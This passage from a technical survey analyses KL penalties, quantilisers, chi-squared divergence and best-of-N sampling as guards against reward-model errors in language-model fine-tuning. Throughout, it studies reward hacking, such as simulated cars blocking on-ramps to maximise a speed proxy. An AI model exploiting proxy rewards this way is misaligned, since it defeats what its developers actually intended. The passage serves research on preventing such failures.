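The guarantee contains the term c · (1 − q)/q, which grows without bound if there is no limit on how much the estimate can undervalue good answers. Undervaluation matters because people have good habits that the score leaves out. Demonstrations may look adequate on average only because those habits make up for serious flaws, and selecting for a high score can remove the habits and keep the flaws. Carey proves that if errors can be arbitrarily large in both directions, only the reference policy has any guarantee.

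He also considers errors that never overvalue an answer by more than c but can undervalue it by any amount. The best guarantee then comes from either always taking the top-scoring answer or copying the reference, never from a quantiliser in between. The case for a cap is therefore strong when a few answers are disastrously overrated, and weak when the score leaves out much of what makes ordinary answers good.

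Carey tested quantilisers on three simulated control tasks and games with deliberately flawed scores. In one, a hopping robot was rewarded for leaning forward, and a reinforcement learning agent trained on that reward leaned forward and fell over. The quantilisers, which learned by imitating the best-scoring recordings of human play, beat the reinforcement learning agents on all three tasks. But only the quantiliser with q = 0.01 on the hopping task did substantially better than plain imitation of all the recordings. On the other two tasks, quantilisers did somewhat worse than plain imitation. The abstract's claim that quantilisation "outperforms baselines on these tasks" is therefore too strong. The theory did not predict this pattern either, since the guarantee applied only to a pinball game, and quantilisers did not do best there. Carey points out that the guarantee covers an exact quantiliser,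 whereas his were learned imperfectly from a sample of recordings.

MIRI adds that quantilisers do badly in repeated games and when the reference's ordinary actions tend to be very good or very bad. Repetition weakens the cap because the probability ratios multiply. If each of ten successive choices has a cap of 10, a particular sequence of choices can become 10^10 times as likely as under the reference. A developer who wants a cap of 10 on a whole answer or plan has to apply it to the whole, not to each step.

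### The penalty as insurance against an adversary

The caps express the KL penalty as a limit on how far probabilities can move. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, instead interpret it as preparation for a hostile change in the reward. Their β is the inverse of the one used here. Their analysis covers sequences of decisions, but the argument is simplest for a single choice.

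An imagined adversary sees the policy π and lowers the reward of each answer y by an amount Δ(y), which may be negative. The adversary may make any change but pays for it, and Brekelmans and colleagues show that the price works like a budget:

Σ π0(y) · exp(Δ(y)/β) ≤ 1.

Lowering the reward of a common answer uses up more of the budget than lowering that of a rare one, and the cost rises exponentially with the size of the cut. To see what the adversary can achieve, subtract the KL penalty from the average cut:

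E[Δ] − β · KL(π‖π0) = β · Σ π(y) · log[π0(y) · exp(Δ(y)/β) / π(y)].

An average of logs is never more than the log of the average, so the right-hand side is at most β · log Σ π0(y) · exp(Δ(y)/β). The budget requires this bound to be at most zero. The adversary can therefore lower the policy's expected reward by at most β · KL(π‖π0), and it reaches this limit by setting Δ(y) = β · log[π(y)/π0(y)]. The penalised objective J(π) therefore equals the policy's expected reward after the worst change within the budget. Since the tilted policy maximises J, it has the highest worst-case expected reward of any policy.

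With β = 1, the worst change to the three summaries' rewards lowers C by 1.23 and B by 0.23 and raises A by 0.77. All three summaries are then worth 0.77, so the chooser has no reason to prefer one to another. Brekelmans and colleagues call this indifference, a familiar property of equilibria in game theory.

The budget limits what the guarantee covers. It implies that the cuts can't have a positive average under the reference, because the average of exp(Δ/β) is at least exp(E[Δ]/β). The actual error in the example is 1.5 on C and zero elsewhere, which breaks the budget at every β. At β = 1 the true reward is only 0.55, well below the supposed guarantee of 0.77. The same derivation without the budget gives a bound that always holds:

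E[r] ≥ J(π) − β · log E[exp(ε/β)],

where the first expectation is under π and the second under the reference. In the example, this guarantees 0.77 − 0.30 = 0.47, which is still better than the reference policy's 0.35. But it requires some knowledge of the errors, and it guarantees nothing if very large errors are common enough to make the last term infinite.

### Which adversary is realistic?

A frequent objection is that nearly every sensible regulariser is the best reply to some adversary. Convex duality can turn any well-behaved convex penalty into a game against an opponent who is penalised for changing the reward, and Brekelmans and colleagues do this for a whole family of divergences. They also find that two regularisers can produce the same policy but protect against different sets of rewards. An entropy bonus and a KL penalty toward the uniform policy do so because their objectives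 differ by a constant. The existence of an adversary is therefore evidence for a KL penalty only if that adversary's changes to the reward resemble the errors that reward estimates really contain.

In one of their own experiments, the adversary changes the rewards in a strange way. An agent in a small grid world earns 5 points for reaching a pill and loses 1 for stepping into water. When the agent is next to the pill, the worst-case change lowers the reward for moving toward the pill and raises the reward for moving toward the water. The adversary makes that increase only because its budget requires it to balance cuts with increases, and few designers would worry that they had set the reward for moving toward the water too low.

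The KL adversary is more believable in how it treats rare answers. If a group of answers has total probability p under the reference, the adversary can lower their reward by up to β · log(1/p) within its budget. That is 2.3β for a group with probability one in ten and 13.8β for one in a million. Reward models usually learn from comparisons of answers that are typical of the reference or of models close to it, so one would expect larger errors on answers that the reference rarely gives. Whether the possible error grows with the logarithm of rarity is an empirical question that small constructed problems like the grid world can't settle.

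The quantiliser assumes a different adversary, which can assign any amount of harm to any answer as long as the reference policy's average harm stays below a fixed level. This assumption suits rare disasters whose size no one can bound in advance. It suits independent noise of equal size much less well, because such noise doesn't react to the policy, so pulling the policy toward uniform only lowers expected true reward. Guarding against disasters lowers reward in ordinary cases, so someone who wants the highest average reward should do it only if the disasters are likely or harmful enough.

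### When a penalised policy must beat the reference

Nishimori and colleagues prove a different kind of guarantee, which depends on the order of the estimated rewards rather than the size of their errors. If the estimate is higher whenever one answer is truly better than another, the tilted policy has a strictly higher expected true reward than the reference at every β. The theorem also assumes a finite set of answers, a reference that gives every answer nonzero probability, and at least two answers with different true rewards.

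By the covariance identity for steps of any size, the gain in expected true reward is the covariance, under the reference, between r(y) and the ratio w(y) = πβ(y)/π0(y). For two answers y and y′ drawn independently from the reference, this covariance is half the average of

(r(y) − r(y′)) · (w(y) − w(y′)).

With a correct ranking, the truly better answer also has the larger ratio, so the product is never negative and is sometimes positive.

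The theorem guarantees that a developer who trusts only the order of the scores can optimise with any β and still improve on the reference. It doesn't show that the penalty itself helps, because when the ranking is correct, the top-scoring answer is the best one, and optimising without a penalty would pick it. A tilted policy can also improve on the reference when the ranking is wrong. In the example of the three summaries, the scores wrongly place C above B, yet every tilted policy in the earlier table beats the reference.

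Nishimori and colleagues also explain how noisy comparisons could yield a correct ranking. They train the reward model with a symmetric loss, whose values at z and −z always add up to the same constant. With this loss, noise that flips each label with a fixed probability below one half doesn't change which reward model fits best. The proof requires that the preferences without noise agree with the true reward and that every pair of answers has some chance of appearing in the data. It also assumes unlimited data and noise that doesn't depend on the answers. They acknowledge that these last two assumptions are unrealistic. Annotators, for example, make more mistakes on pairs of similar quality.

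In their experiments, reward models trained with symmetric losses still misranked many pairs. The models were trained to identify the larger of two handwritten digits. With 40 per cent of the labels flipped, the best symmetric loss ranked 70.8 per cent of test pairs correctly, compared with 58.3 per cent for the usual logistic loss. Even with clean labels, about 8 per cent of pairs were ranked wrongly. In a further test on a language model, symmetric losses mostly gave higher win rates than the standard method when labels were noisy. Every method in that test used a β of 0.1, so the gain came from the loss and not from the penalty.

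### References that carry information

Two demonstrations from before 2025 show a penalty of this kind improving results under noise, and in both the gain has a specific source. Gupta, Hill and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian regularization of empirical MDPs*, studied Markov decision processes, in which each action brings a reward and moves the system to a new state. In one simulation they built a process with 1,000 states and two actions, where action 0 was better in about 82 per cent of the states. They estimated the process from 100 samples per state and added to the rewards normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1.5. The optimal policy for these estimates chose action 1 in more than 30 per cent of the states, although action 1 was better in only about 18 per cent.

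A KL penalty toward a reference policy that favoured action 0 raised true performance above that of the unpenalised policy. As the reference favoured action 0 more strongly, performance improved at first, then fell because the policy began to choose action 0 in states where action 1 was better. The gain depended on the reference being right in about four out of five states.

Gupta and colleagues note that penalising divergence from a reference is the same as adding β · log π0(a) to the reward of each action a and then rewarding entropy. The entropy reward only adds randomness, but the added log term works much like the Bayesian correction. When every action has the same normal noise and its own prior mean m(a), the corrected estimate is highest for the action with the highest r̂(a) + (σ²/τ²) · m(a), so the correction also adds a bonus for actions with a good record. A well-chosen reference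 can therefore supply the prior that the correction needs, which the estimated-optimal policy on raw scores ignores.

Their second experiment suggests that most of the KL penalty's benefit comes from the bonus. Using the logs of an online shop, they chose between two search algorithms for each of 135,000 queries, knowing that the newer algorithm was better on average. The best KL penalty improved on always using the newer one by 0.69 per cent. This penalty had a strength of only 0.001 and a reference probability of 10^−8 for the older algorithm, which is equivalent to subtracting about 0.018 from the older algorithm's score. A deterministic rule that subtracted 0.02 from that score gained about 0.7 per cent. With the same settings and a different pair of algorithms, the KL penalty gained 0.207 per cent over always using the newer one and the deterministic rule gained 0.214 per cent, while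 the unpenalised policy lost 0.1 per cent.

The other demonstration, a mid-2010s algorithm called G-learning, doesn't depend on an informative reference. It modifies Q-learning, which estimates the long-run value of each action in each state by updating the estimate toward the immediate reward plus the highest estimate in the next state. That highest estimate is biased upward by the optimiser's curse, and the updates spread the bias to earlier states. An action can then look good merely because it leads to a state with many noisy options, so the bias can change the ranking of actions even when all the estimates are equally noisy. Q-learning spends much of its early training correcting these errors.

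G-learning penalises deterministic policies at the start of training, which replaces the maximum with a softer value. For a uniform reference, this value is β · log of the average of exp(r̂/β). With Smith and Winkler's three worthless options, the maximum estimate averages 0.85, while the soft value with β = 2 averages 0.16. But the soft value underestimates the best option when the options really differ. If their true values are −1, 0 and 1 and there is no noise, the soft value is still 0.16, although the best option is worth 1. The penalty therefore has to fade as the estimates improve.

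G-learning's advantage over Q-learning in several noisy examples was faster convergence. In those examples, as in a bandit problem, further experience averages out the noise. Further training against a fixed reward model doesn't average out the model's errors, so a developer using one can't assume that a strong initial penalty will become safe to remove later.

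## The case against KL divergence as the measure of distance

If the reward error is heavy-tailed, the general bound on true reward from the previous section gives no guarantee at any β. Critics of KL divergence therefore propose distances that penalise large probability ratios more heavily, most often the chi-squared divergence.

### Unlimited error at almost no KL

A quantity is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds x falls more slowly than exp(−ax) for every positive a. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the estimated reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy and has a finite mean, then for any target and any KL limit above zero, some policy within the limit has an average estimated reward at least as high as the target.

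For example, suppose that under the reference policy the error exceeds t with probability 1/t², for every t of at least 1. Errors above 10,000 then occur in one answer in 100 million and average 20,000. Consider a policy that gives such answers with probability 0.001 and otherwise behaves like the reference. Its mean error is higher by about 0.001 · 20,000 = 20. Its KL divergence is

0.001 · log(0.001/10^−8) + 0.999 · log(0.999/(1 − 10^−8)),

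which is about 0.01 nats, or roughly a twentieth of the divergence of best-of-2. Rarer errors are cheaper still. Giving errors above 1 million a probability of 0.00001 raises the mean by the same 20 and costs only 0.00015 nats.

The same proof works for any heavy-tailed error. Suppose a policy raises the probability of an error above t from p, its value under the reference policy, to c/t. The mean error then rises by at least about c, because each of these answers has an error of more than t. The KL divergence is at most about (c/t) · log(1/p). If p were exp(−a·t), log(1/p) would be a·t, and the divergence would stay near a·c however large t became. With a heavy tail, log(1/p) grows more slowly than any multiple of t, so the divergence goes to zero as t grows.

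To apply this to a language model, Kwa and colleagues multiply the probability of each complete answer by a factor that depends only on its score, then work out the next-token probabilities that produce the resulting distribution. They can do this because the tokens fully determine the answer and the score depends only on the finished text.

They also prove that a light-tailed quantity can't change much when the KL divergence is small. So if true reward is light-tailed and the error is heavy-tailed, there are policies whose estimated reward grows without limit while their true reward approaches the reference policy's. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. "Catastrophic" here means that optimisation doesn't improve the answers, not that it makes them worse than the reference's.

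The result reverses when errors are light-tailed and independent of true reward. In that case, if true reward has no upper limit, the tilted policy's true reward grows without limit as β goes to zero. Independence lets the tilt factorise, as in the earlier Gaussian calculation, so exp(r/β) acts on true reward just as it would without error. (Strictly, the tails have to fall faster than every exponential, because an exactly exponential tail makes Z infinite once β is small enough.) KL regularisation therefore does little to improve true reward at either extreme, because it fails to contain heavy-tailed errors, and a weaker penalty is always better when errors are light-tailed and independent.

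Using a different distance does not automatically restore the gain either. Kwa and colleagues also study a policy that samples from the reference but keeps only answers that score above a threshold, which amounts to a quantiliser. If the error is independent of true reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true reward of the kept answers falls back to the reference's average as the threshold rises. Extreme scores then come almost entirely from extreme errors and carry no information about quality, as with the estimate of 10 that was corrected to about 0.1 in the earlier example with occasional huge errors.

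### Do reward models have heavy tails?

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and a smaller one built on Pythia 1.4B. They scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens with each model. They also used Starling to score 16,000 shorter sequences generated by Llama 7B-chat. The smaller model's scores on random text and Starling's scores on generated text were approximately normal. Starling's scores on random text were harder to classify because of an outlier, but were consistent with a light tail.

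Samples of this size can't reveal an error that occurs once in 100 million answers, so Kwa and colleagues also searched for high-scoring sequences with a method developed for finding adversarial prompts. The best sequence scored 2.2377, compared with an average of 0.3329 for the chat model's own text. Its log-probability under the chat model was about −1,340. A policy that produces this sequence 1 per cent of the time and otherwise copies the chat model has a KL divergence of about 0.01 · (log 0.01 + 1,339.7), or 13.35 nats. Its estimated reward rises by 0.01 · (2.2377 − 0.3329), or 0.019. (The paper reports a gain of 0.02571, which doesn't match its formula.) If scores are normally distributed, a tilted policy with the same divergence gains about 5.2 standard deviations.

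This exploit therefore gains very little reward for the KL divergence it requires, but the calculation covers only one exact sequence. The set of all sequences with similar scores could be far more probable under the chat model, and a policy spread over that set would have a smaller KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger search could still find heavy tails. They also expect heavy-tailed rewards to be more likely in future systems, because many real-world quantities, such as financial returns, have heavy tails.

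Their theorem shows that bad policies with a small KL divergence exist, not that training finds them. They point out that these policies are only one family among the high-scoring ones, and that an optimiser is more likely to let both the reward and the divergence grow. Suppose the worst exploits are overrated by 20,000 points and have a reference probability of one in 100 million. Always choosing them gives a KL divergence of only 18.4 nats, so at β = 1 the optimal policy moves almost all its probability to them. Preventing this requires a β of more than 1,000. At that level, a one-point difference in score between two ordinary answers changes their relative probability by only 0.1 per cent, so in practice no β both blocks the exploits and makes use of the ordinary scores.

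The low-KL policies matter more when a developer caps the KL divergence or adjusts β to hold it near a target. Kwa and colleagues argue informally that true reward would then probably end up near the reference policy's. A policy at the KL limit can make its exploits more extreme and stay within the limit by exploiting less often or by letting the quality of its other answers fall. Once exploits supply most of the estimated reward, the policy loses less by letting quality fall.

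The favourable result for light-tailed errors depends on the error being independent of true reward, which Kwa and colleagues think real errors violate. In their counterexample, true reward is standard normal. The error is normal with variance 4 when true reward lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The error averages zero at every level of true reward, but raising the score threshold no longer raises average true reward without limit, because the highest scores come from mediocre answers with large errors. They give the limit of average true reward as 0, but it should be 1, because mediocre answers with true reward near 1 need the smallest errors to pass the threshold and so, at high thresholds, are far more likely to pass than the other mediocre answers.

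A simple way to rule out catastrophic Goodhart is to clip or rescale the scores so that they are bounded, but this can introduce another error if true reward is heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent whose developer clips its profits. The agent would then have no incentive to account for the size of huge gains or losses.

### What chi-squared divergence controls

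Write w(y) = π(y)/π0(y) for the ratio of an answer's probabilities, and E0 for an average under the reference. The chi-squared divergence is

χ²(π‖π0) = E0[(w − 1)²],

which also equals the average of w under π, minus 1. An answer with a ratio of 1 million contributes log(1,000,000) = 13.8 to the average that defines KL divergence, but 1 million to the one that defines chi-squared. In the example with the 1/t² tail, the policy with a KL divergence of 0.01 nats has a chi-squared divergence of about 100.

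The main argument for chi-squared takes two lines. Since w − 1 averages zero under the reference, the rise in mean error is

E[ε] − E0[ε] = E0[(w − 1) · (ε − E0[ε])],

and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality this is at most

√(χ²(π‖π0) · Var0(ε)),

where Var0(ε) is the variance of the error under the reference. The bound requires no independence and no particular shape of distribution. It also uses only the error's variance on the reference's own answers, which a developer can estimate by obtaining trusted scores for a sample of them.

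Limiting chi-squared divergence bounds the rise in mean error only if the error has finite variance, and an error with a 1/t² tail does not. With that tail, a policy can raise the mean error without limit at a chi-squared divergence of 100, though only slowly, by spreading the extra probability over errors of many sizes. With a 1/t³ tail, the variance is 0.75, and raising the mean error by 20 takes a chi-squared divergence of at least 20²/0.75 = 533. Getting the same increase by adding probability only to errors above 10,000 takes a chi-squared divergence of 1.8 million, and more at higher thresholds, but a KL divergence of only 0.027 nats.

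Rényi divergences extend the argument to other tails, with heavier tails requiring a higher order. By Hölder's inequality, which generalises Cauchy–Schwarz, a limit on the divergence of order α limits the optimised policy's mean error if the average of |ε|^(α/(α−1)) under the reference is finite. KL, at order 1, requires a finite average of an exponential of the error. Chi-squared corresponds to order 2 and requires a finite average of ε². Order 3 requires only a finite average of |ε|^1.5, which the 1/t² tail has. At infinite order, which is the quantiliser's case, a finite average of |ε| is enough.

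*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves a related result for sub-Weibull tails, which fall at least as fast as exp(−x^a) for some positive a. For these tails, a fixed limit on the Rényi divergence of any order above 1 also limits the gain in estimated reward. Sub-Weibull tails can be heavy enough that a fixed limit on KL divergence doesn't limit this gain, but they don't include power laws such as 1/t².

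KL divergence gives a tighter bound than chi-squared when the errors have light tails. In the earlier Gaussian calculation, the tilted policy at 8 nats has a chi-squared divergence of about 8.9 million. The chi-squared bound allows the mean error to rise by 2,981, while the KL bound for normal errors allows 4 and the actual rise is 2.83. KL divergence is therefore much more informative for someone who knows that the errors are close to normal, but it gives no bound to someone who knows only their variance.

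The penalties also produce differently shaped policies. Maximising E[r̂] − (β/2) · χ² gives

π(y) = π0(y) · max(0, 1 + (r̂(y) − z)/β),

where the constant z makes the probabilities sum to one. The probability ratio now rises linearly with the score, not exponentially, and a low enough score takes an answer's probability to exactly zero. For the three summaries, β = 0.5 gives A, B and C probabilities of 0, 0.6 and 0.4 and a true reward of 0.80. This is the best that any β achieves under the chi-squared penalty, compared with 0.60 under the KL penalty and 0.875 for the best quantiliser. The example suits penalties on large ratios, because all its error is on the answer that the reference gives least often.

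### Chi-squared preference optimisation

In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) build this idea into direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO rearranges the formula for the tilted policy into r̂(y) = β · log w(y) plus a constant. It then substitutes this into the Bradley–Terry likelihood and looks for the policy that makes the recorded choices most likely.

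The χPO algorithm replaces log w with w + log w and clips the difference between the two answers' implied rewards. The w term comes from a chi-squared penalty, and the log w term comes from a KL penalty of the same strength. A chi-squared penalty alone wouldn't work here because it can give several answers a probability of exactly zero, which makes their different scores impossible to recover. The KL penalty keeps every probability positive.

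The guarantee depends on coverage, which for a policy π they measure by C(π), the average of w under π. This equals 1 + χ²(π‖π0), so a low C(π) means good coverage. A policy that always gives one answer, with a reference probability of 1 in 100, has a C of 100. With n comparisons of answers sampled from the reference, and with β tuned for a comparison policy π*, the true reward of χPO's policy falls short of π*'s by at most an amount of order

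√(C(π*)/n),

leaving out constants and a term for the number of candidate policies. The quality of the data on π* alone determines this bound. Ordinary DPO's bound depends on the worst-covered policy that training could choose, even if π* itself is well covered.

KL lacks this guarantee because it allows very large probability ratios between the optimised policy and the reference. If rewards lie between 0 and R, the KL-optimal policy can multiply an answer's probability by up to exp(R/β), while under the mixed penalty the factor is at most of order 1 + R/β. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, these are about 22,000 and 11. If an answer is likely to appear only about once in n comparisons, a KL penalty keeps it rare only if β is larger than about R/log n. That threshold shrinks very slowly as the data grows, and a β that large gives up reward on well-measured answers. Huang, Zhan and colleagues construct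 a problem in which DPO's shortfall falls only as 1/log n at its best β, while χPO's falls as 1/√n. Ignoring constants, these are 0.07 and 0.001 after a million comparisons.

The theorem also assumes that the Bradley–Terry model is right and that the candidate policies include the best policy under the mixed penalty. Its constants contain a factor of exp(2R), about 22,000 for R = 5, so the theorem is more informative about the rate of improvement than about any real dataset. The best β depends on C(π*) and the true rewards, and Huang, Zhan and colleagues say it is unclear how to choose β from data.

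Their experiment on a summarisation task compares win rates, averaged over three seeds.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO win rate (%) | DPO win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 | 55.8 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 | 50.3 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 | 38.0 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 | 14.7 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 | 3.4 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 | 0.5 |

At DPO's standard setting, one pass with β = 0.05, χPO and DPO differ by less than the standard errors. χPO still works at settings where DPO fails, partly because it adds a chi-squared penalty to the KL penalty and so holds the policy closer to the reference at the same β. The table doesn't show that χPO's best policy is much better than a well-tuned DPO policy.

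Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, extend the theory to f-divergences, which average a convex function f of the ratio w under the reference. KL uses w · log w and chi-squared uses (w − 1)². In their online setting, the learner keeps collecting comparisons of answers from its current policies. For every f that meets their conditions, the total regret of one of their algorithms grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds. The constant in the regret bound is 1 for KL, below 1 for the mix of chi-squared and KL, and 1 or more for forward KL, which averages the log ratio under the reference instead of the new policy.

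This result supports chi-squared less than it appears to. Wu and colleagues measure each policy's shortfall on its own penalised objective, so a smaller constant doesn't imply a higher true reward. The constant reflects how strongly an error in the estimated reward moves the policy, and a heavier penalty reduces that sensitivity by design. In their simulations, which have ten fixed actions and linear rewards, the chi-squared mix also has smaller shortfalls, but these are again measured on each policy's own objective. χPO replaced KL mainly because data on rare answers were scarce, and collecting new comparisons also eases that shortage.

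### Correlated proxies and state visits

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) calls an estimated reward a correlated proxy if it has a positive correlation ρ with the true reward over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. It defines reward hacking as occurring when a policy optimised for the proxy has a lower true reward than the reference policy.

One of their examples is a traffic simulator in which a few autonomous cars drive among human drivers. The true reward is the negative of total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. Under ordinary human driving, higher speeds are correlated with shorter commutes. When an algorithm optimises average speed, the autonomous cars block the on-ramps to keep highway traffic moving freely, and the cars stuck behind them never arrive.

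From this definition they derive a lower bound on the gain in true reward. Rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference. The proxy is then ρ · r + √(1 − ρ²) · u, where u has variance 1 and is uncorrelated with r. By the Cauchy–Schwarz argument, no policy can raise the mean of u by more than √χ², so

gain in r ≥ (gain in r̂ − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²)) / ρ,

with both gains in standard deviations. Maximising the right-hand side means penalising the square root of the chi-squared divergence with a weight of √(1 − ρ²), which is 0.87 for ρ = 0.5 and 0.44 for ρ = 0.9. A better proxy needs less of a pull. Estimating ρ takes some measurements of true reward, but only on the reference policy's behaviour.

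For a single choice with bounded scores, some policy always has a positive guaranteed gain. A policy that reweights answers linearly by score, by a small enough amount to keep every probability positive, raises r̂ by √χ². In a sequence of decisions, there may be no policy that visits the states in those proportions. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore claim only that a developer who finds a policy with a positive right-hand side can be sure it improves on the reference.

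The χ² divergence used by Laidlaw and colleagues compares occupancy measures, meaning how often each policy visits each state and takes each action there, with later visits counting for less. The KL penalty in RLHF instead compares action probabilities in each state. In a simulation of diabetes treatment where the proxy reward includes the cost of insulin, a policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step stays close to the reference in its actions, but over time the patient's glucose moves far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty on action probabilities can give a lower bound like theirs in general. The two kinds of penalty are the same for a chatbot that gives one answer to each prompt, but the researchers expect the penalties to differ for agents that use tools or hold long conversations.

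They tested the penalties in five environments. The table gives each method's median true reward over five seeds at its best penalty strength, where "visits" means visits to state-action pairs.

| Environment | Reference | No penalty | KL, actions | Chi-squared, actions | KL, visits | Chi-squared, visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
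| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Tomato-watering grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 6.86 | 9.17 |
| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – | – |

Optimising the proxy with no penalty was far worse than not optimising at all in every environment. Basing the penalty on visits instead of action probabilities helped much more consistently than replacing KL with chi-squared. For glucose, the change to visits improved the KL result from −73.4 to −48.9, and switching to chi-squared then added only 1.3. In the RLHF test, where a larger reward model stood in for true reward, chi-squared's advantage of 0.13 was smaller than the KL result's standard deviation of 0.27. In the pandemic simulation, KL had the higher median, −10.24 against −10.68, when the penalty compared visits to states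 alone. Chi-squared made a large difference only in the tomato-watering grid. Choosing the best penalty strength for each method required the true reward, which a developer usually can't observe for optimised policies.

### Is best-of-N optimal?

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, ask how well any method can do if it draws answers from the reference and scores them with an imperfect reward model. They measure the model's error by its mean squared error under the reference, δ². For any method and any coverage level C of at least 16 that the reference allows, they construct true and estimated rewards for which the method falls short of a policy with coverage coefficient at most C by at least

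¼ · √(C · δ²).

The reward errors can all fall on the good answers. If those answers have a total reference probability of 1/C, a mean squared error of δ² allows an error of δ · √C on each of them. With δ = 0.1 and C = 100, that is an error of 1, and the guaranteed shortfall is at least 0.25. No penalty or selection rule can remove this shortfall without better scores or a reference that gives good answers more often.

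Best-of-N matches this limit, up to constants, if N is well chosen and the comparison policy never makes any answer much more likely than the reference does. It falls short if the ratios of the comparison policy's probabilities to the reference's are moderate on average but very large for a few answers, because best-of-N rarely draws those answers when N is small and draws too many answers with overestimated rewards when N is large. For example, if rewards lie between 0 and 1, a δ of 0.01 allows a worthless answer with a reference probability of 1 in 10,000 to get a perfect score. Best-of-100 draws that answer about 1 per cent of the time, and best-of-10,000 draws it about 63 per cent of the time.

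The alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, samples approximately from the chi-squared-penalised policy by accepting or rejecting draws from the reference. It reaches the limit under average coverage, and extra draws don't make it overoptimise, because β, not the number of draws N, sets how far it moves from the reference. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, best-of-N's accuracy rose and then fell as N grew, while InferenceTimePessimism's accuracy didn't fall.

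Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, dispute the conclusion that best-of-N is suboptimal, which came from a paper Block also worked on. They object to using mean squared error for the reward model's error, because doubling every score changes it but doesn't change which answers best-of-N picks. They also argue that if developers learn about true reward only from comparisons, its numerical average may mean little. They instead measure performance by win rate, the chance that an answer beats one from the reference policy, and the reward model's error by η, how often it misjudges a pair of answers from the reference policy.

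On these measures, best-of-N's shortfall from any comparison policy is, up to logarithmic factors, at most of order N · η plus the part of the comparison policy's probability that exceeds about N times the reference's. A larger N reduces the second term but increases the first. They prove that no method can beat the best such trade-off by more than a logarithmic factor, so best-of-N with a well-chosen N is close to optimal. Best-of-N still overoptimises at large N. To prevent this, they sample at random from the top 1/M of the draws, which is in effect a quantiliser, and its guarantee doesn't get worse as N grows. They also construct cases where the chi-squared version's shortfall in win rate is larger than this rule's by an arbitrarily large factor.

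Both sets of theorems can be true because one concerns win rate and the other average reward. When every answer is either right or wrong, the two measures are equivalent, and both papers find a tuned best-of-N optimal up to logarithmic factors. The measures diverge when a few answers are much better or worse than the rest. A disastrous answer counts as one lost comparison in the win rate, however much harm it does, and Sriraman and Block acknowledge that a small pairwise error doesn't guarantee a high average reward. Win rate is a sensible measure for ranking chatbots on everyday requests, but average reward is better for the rare, severe errors that motivated the case against KL.

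The experiments are inconclusive. Huang, Block and colleagues report several cases where their chi-squared algorithm reached a higher peak than best-of-N, while Sriraman and Block say that tuned best-of-N mostly did as well or better in those same experiments, or needed fewer samples. The practical advantage of the chi-squared version is again that it does less damage when the developer can't tune well. Its guarantee also treats all answers with the same reference probability alike, even if the reward model's estimate is much more reliable for one than for another. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) therefore builds caution into the reward estimates used by best-of-N instead of penalising distance from the reference.

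## The case for scaling the penalty to the reward's uncertainty

KL and chi-squared divergence measure how far a policy has moved from the reference policy, regardless of which reward scores are noisy. A policy can move the same distance by acting on scores accurate to a tenth of a point or on scores little better than guesses. In *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024) argue that the measure of distance should depend on the noise.

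Here, the risk of an optimisation method is the probability that it produces a policy whose true reward is no higher than the reference policy's. The true rewards are fixed, and the probability is over the random errors in the estimates. If a developer retrained the reward model many times and optimised against each copy, the risk would be the share of the resulting policies that failed to improve on the reference.

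### The safest small step

By the covariance identity, a small step under a KL limit raises true reward if Var(r) + Cov(r, ε) is positive under the reference. Suppose the errors are independent and normal, with mean 0 and variance σ²(y), and let r̄ be the reference policy's average true reward. Then Cov(r, ε) = Σ π0(y) · (r(y) − r̄) · ε(y), which is normal with mean 0. The risk is the probability that it is negative enough to cancel Var(r):

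risk = Φ(−Var(r) / √(Σ π0(y)² · (r(y) − r̄)² · σ²(y))),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function.

Neither β nor the size of the KL limit appears in this formula. They affect how far the policy moves but not whether the move is an improvement, which depends on the errors in the reward estimates. Cutting a small KL limit to a quarter of its size halves the step, which halves any gain or loss but doesn't change the probability of a loss.

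The direction of the policy update depends on how distance is measured. Let d(y) = π(y) − π0(y) be the change in each answer's probability. Near the reference, the KL divergence is about half of Σ d(y)²/π0(y). Suppose the trust region (the set of policies within a stated distance of the reference) instead limits Σ h(y) · d(y)² for some positive weights h(y). The step with the highest estimated gain is then proportional to (r̂(y) − m̂)/h(y), where r̂(y) is the estimated reward and the constant m̂ makes the changes sum to zero.

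The true gain, Σ r(y) · d(y), is then proportional to Σ v(y) · r̂(y), where v(y) = (r(y) − m)/h(y) and m is the constant that makes v sum to zero. This sum is normal with mean Σ v(y) · r(y) and variance Σ v(y)² · σ²(y), so the risk is lowest when the ratio of the mean to the standard deviation is highest. Since v sums to zero, subtracting a constant c from every r(y) doesn't change the mean. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

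Σ v · (r − c) ≤ √(Σ v² · σ²) · √(Σ (r − c)²/σ²).

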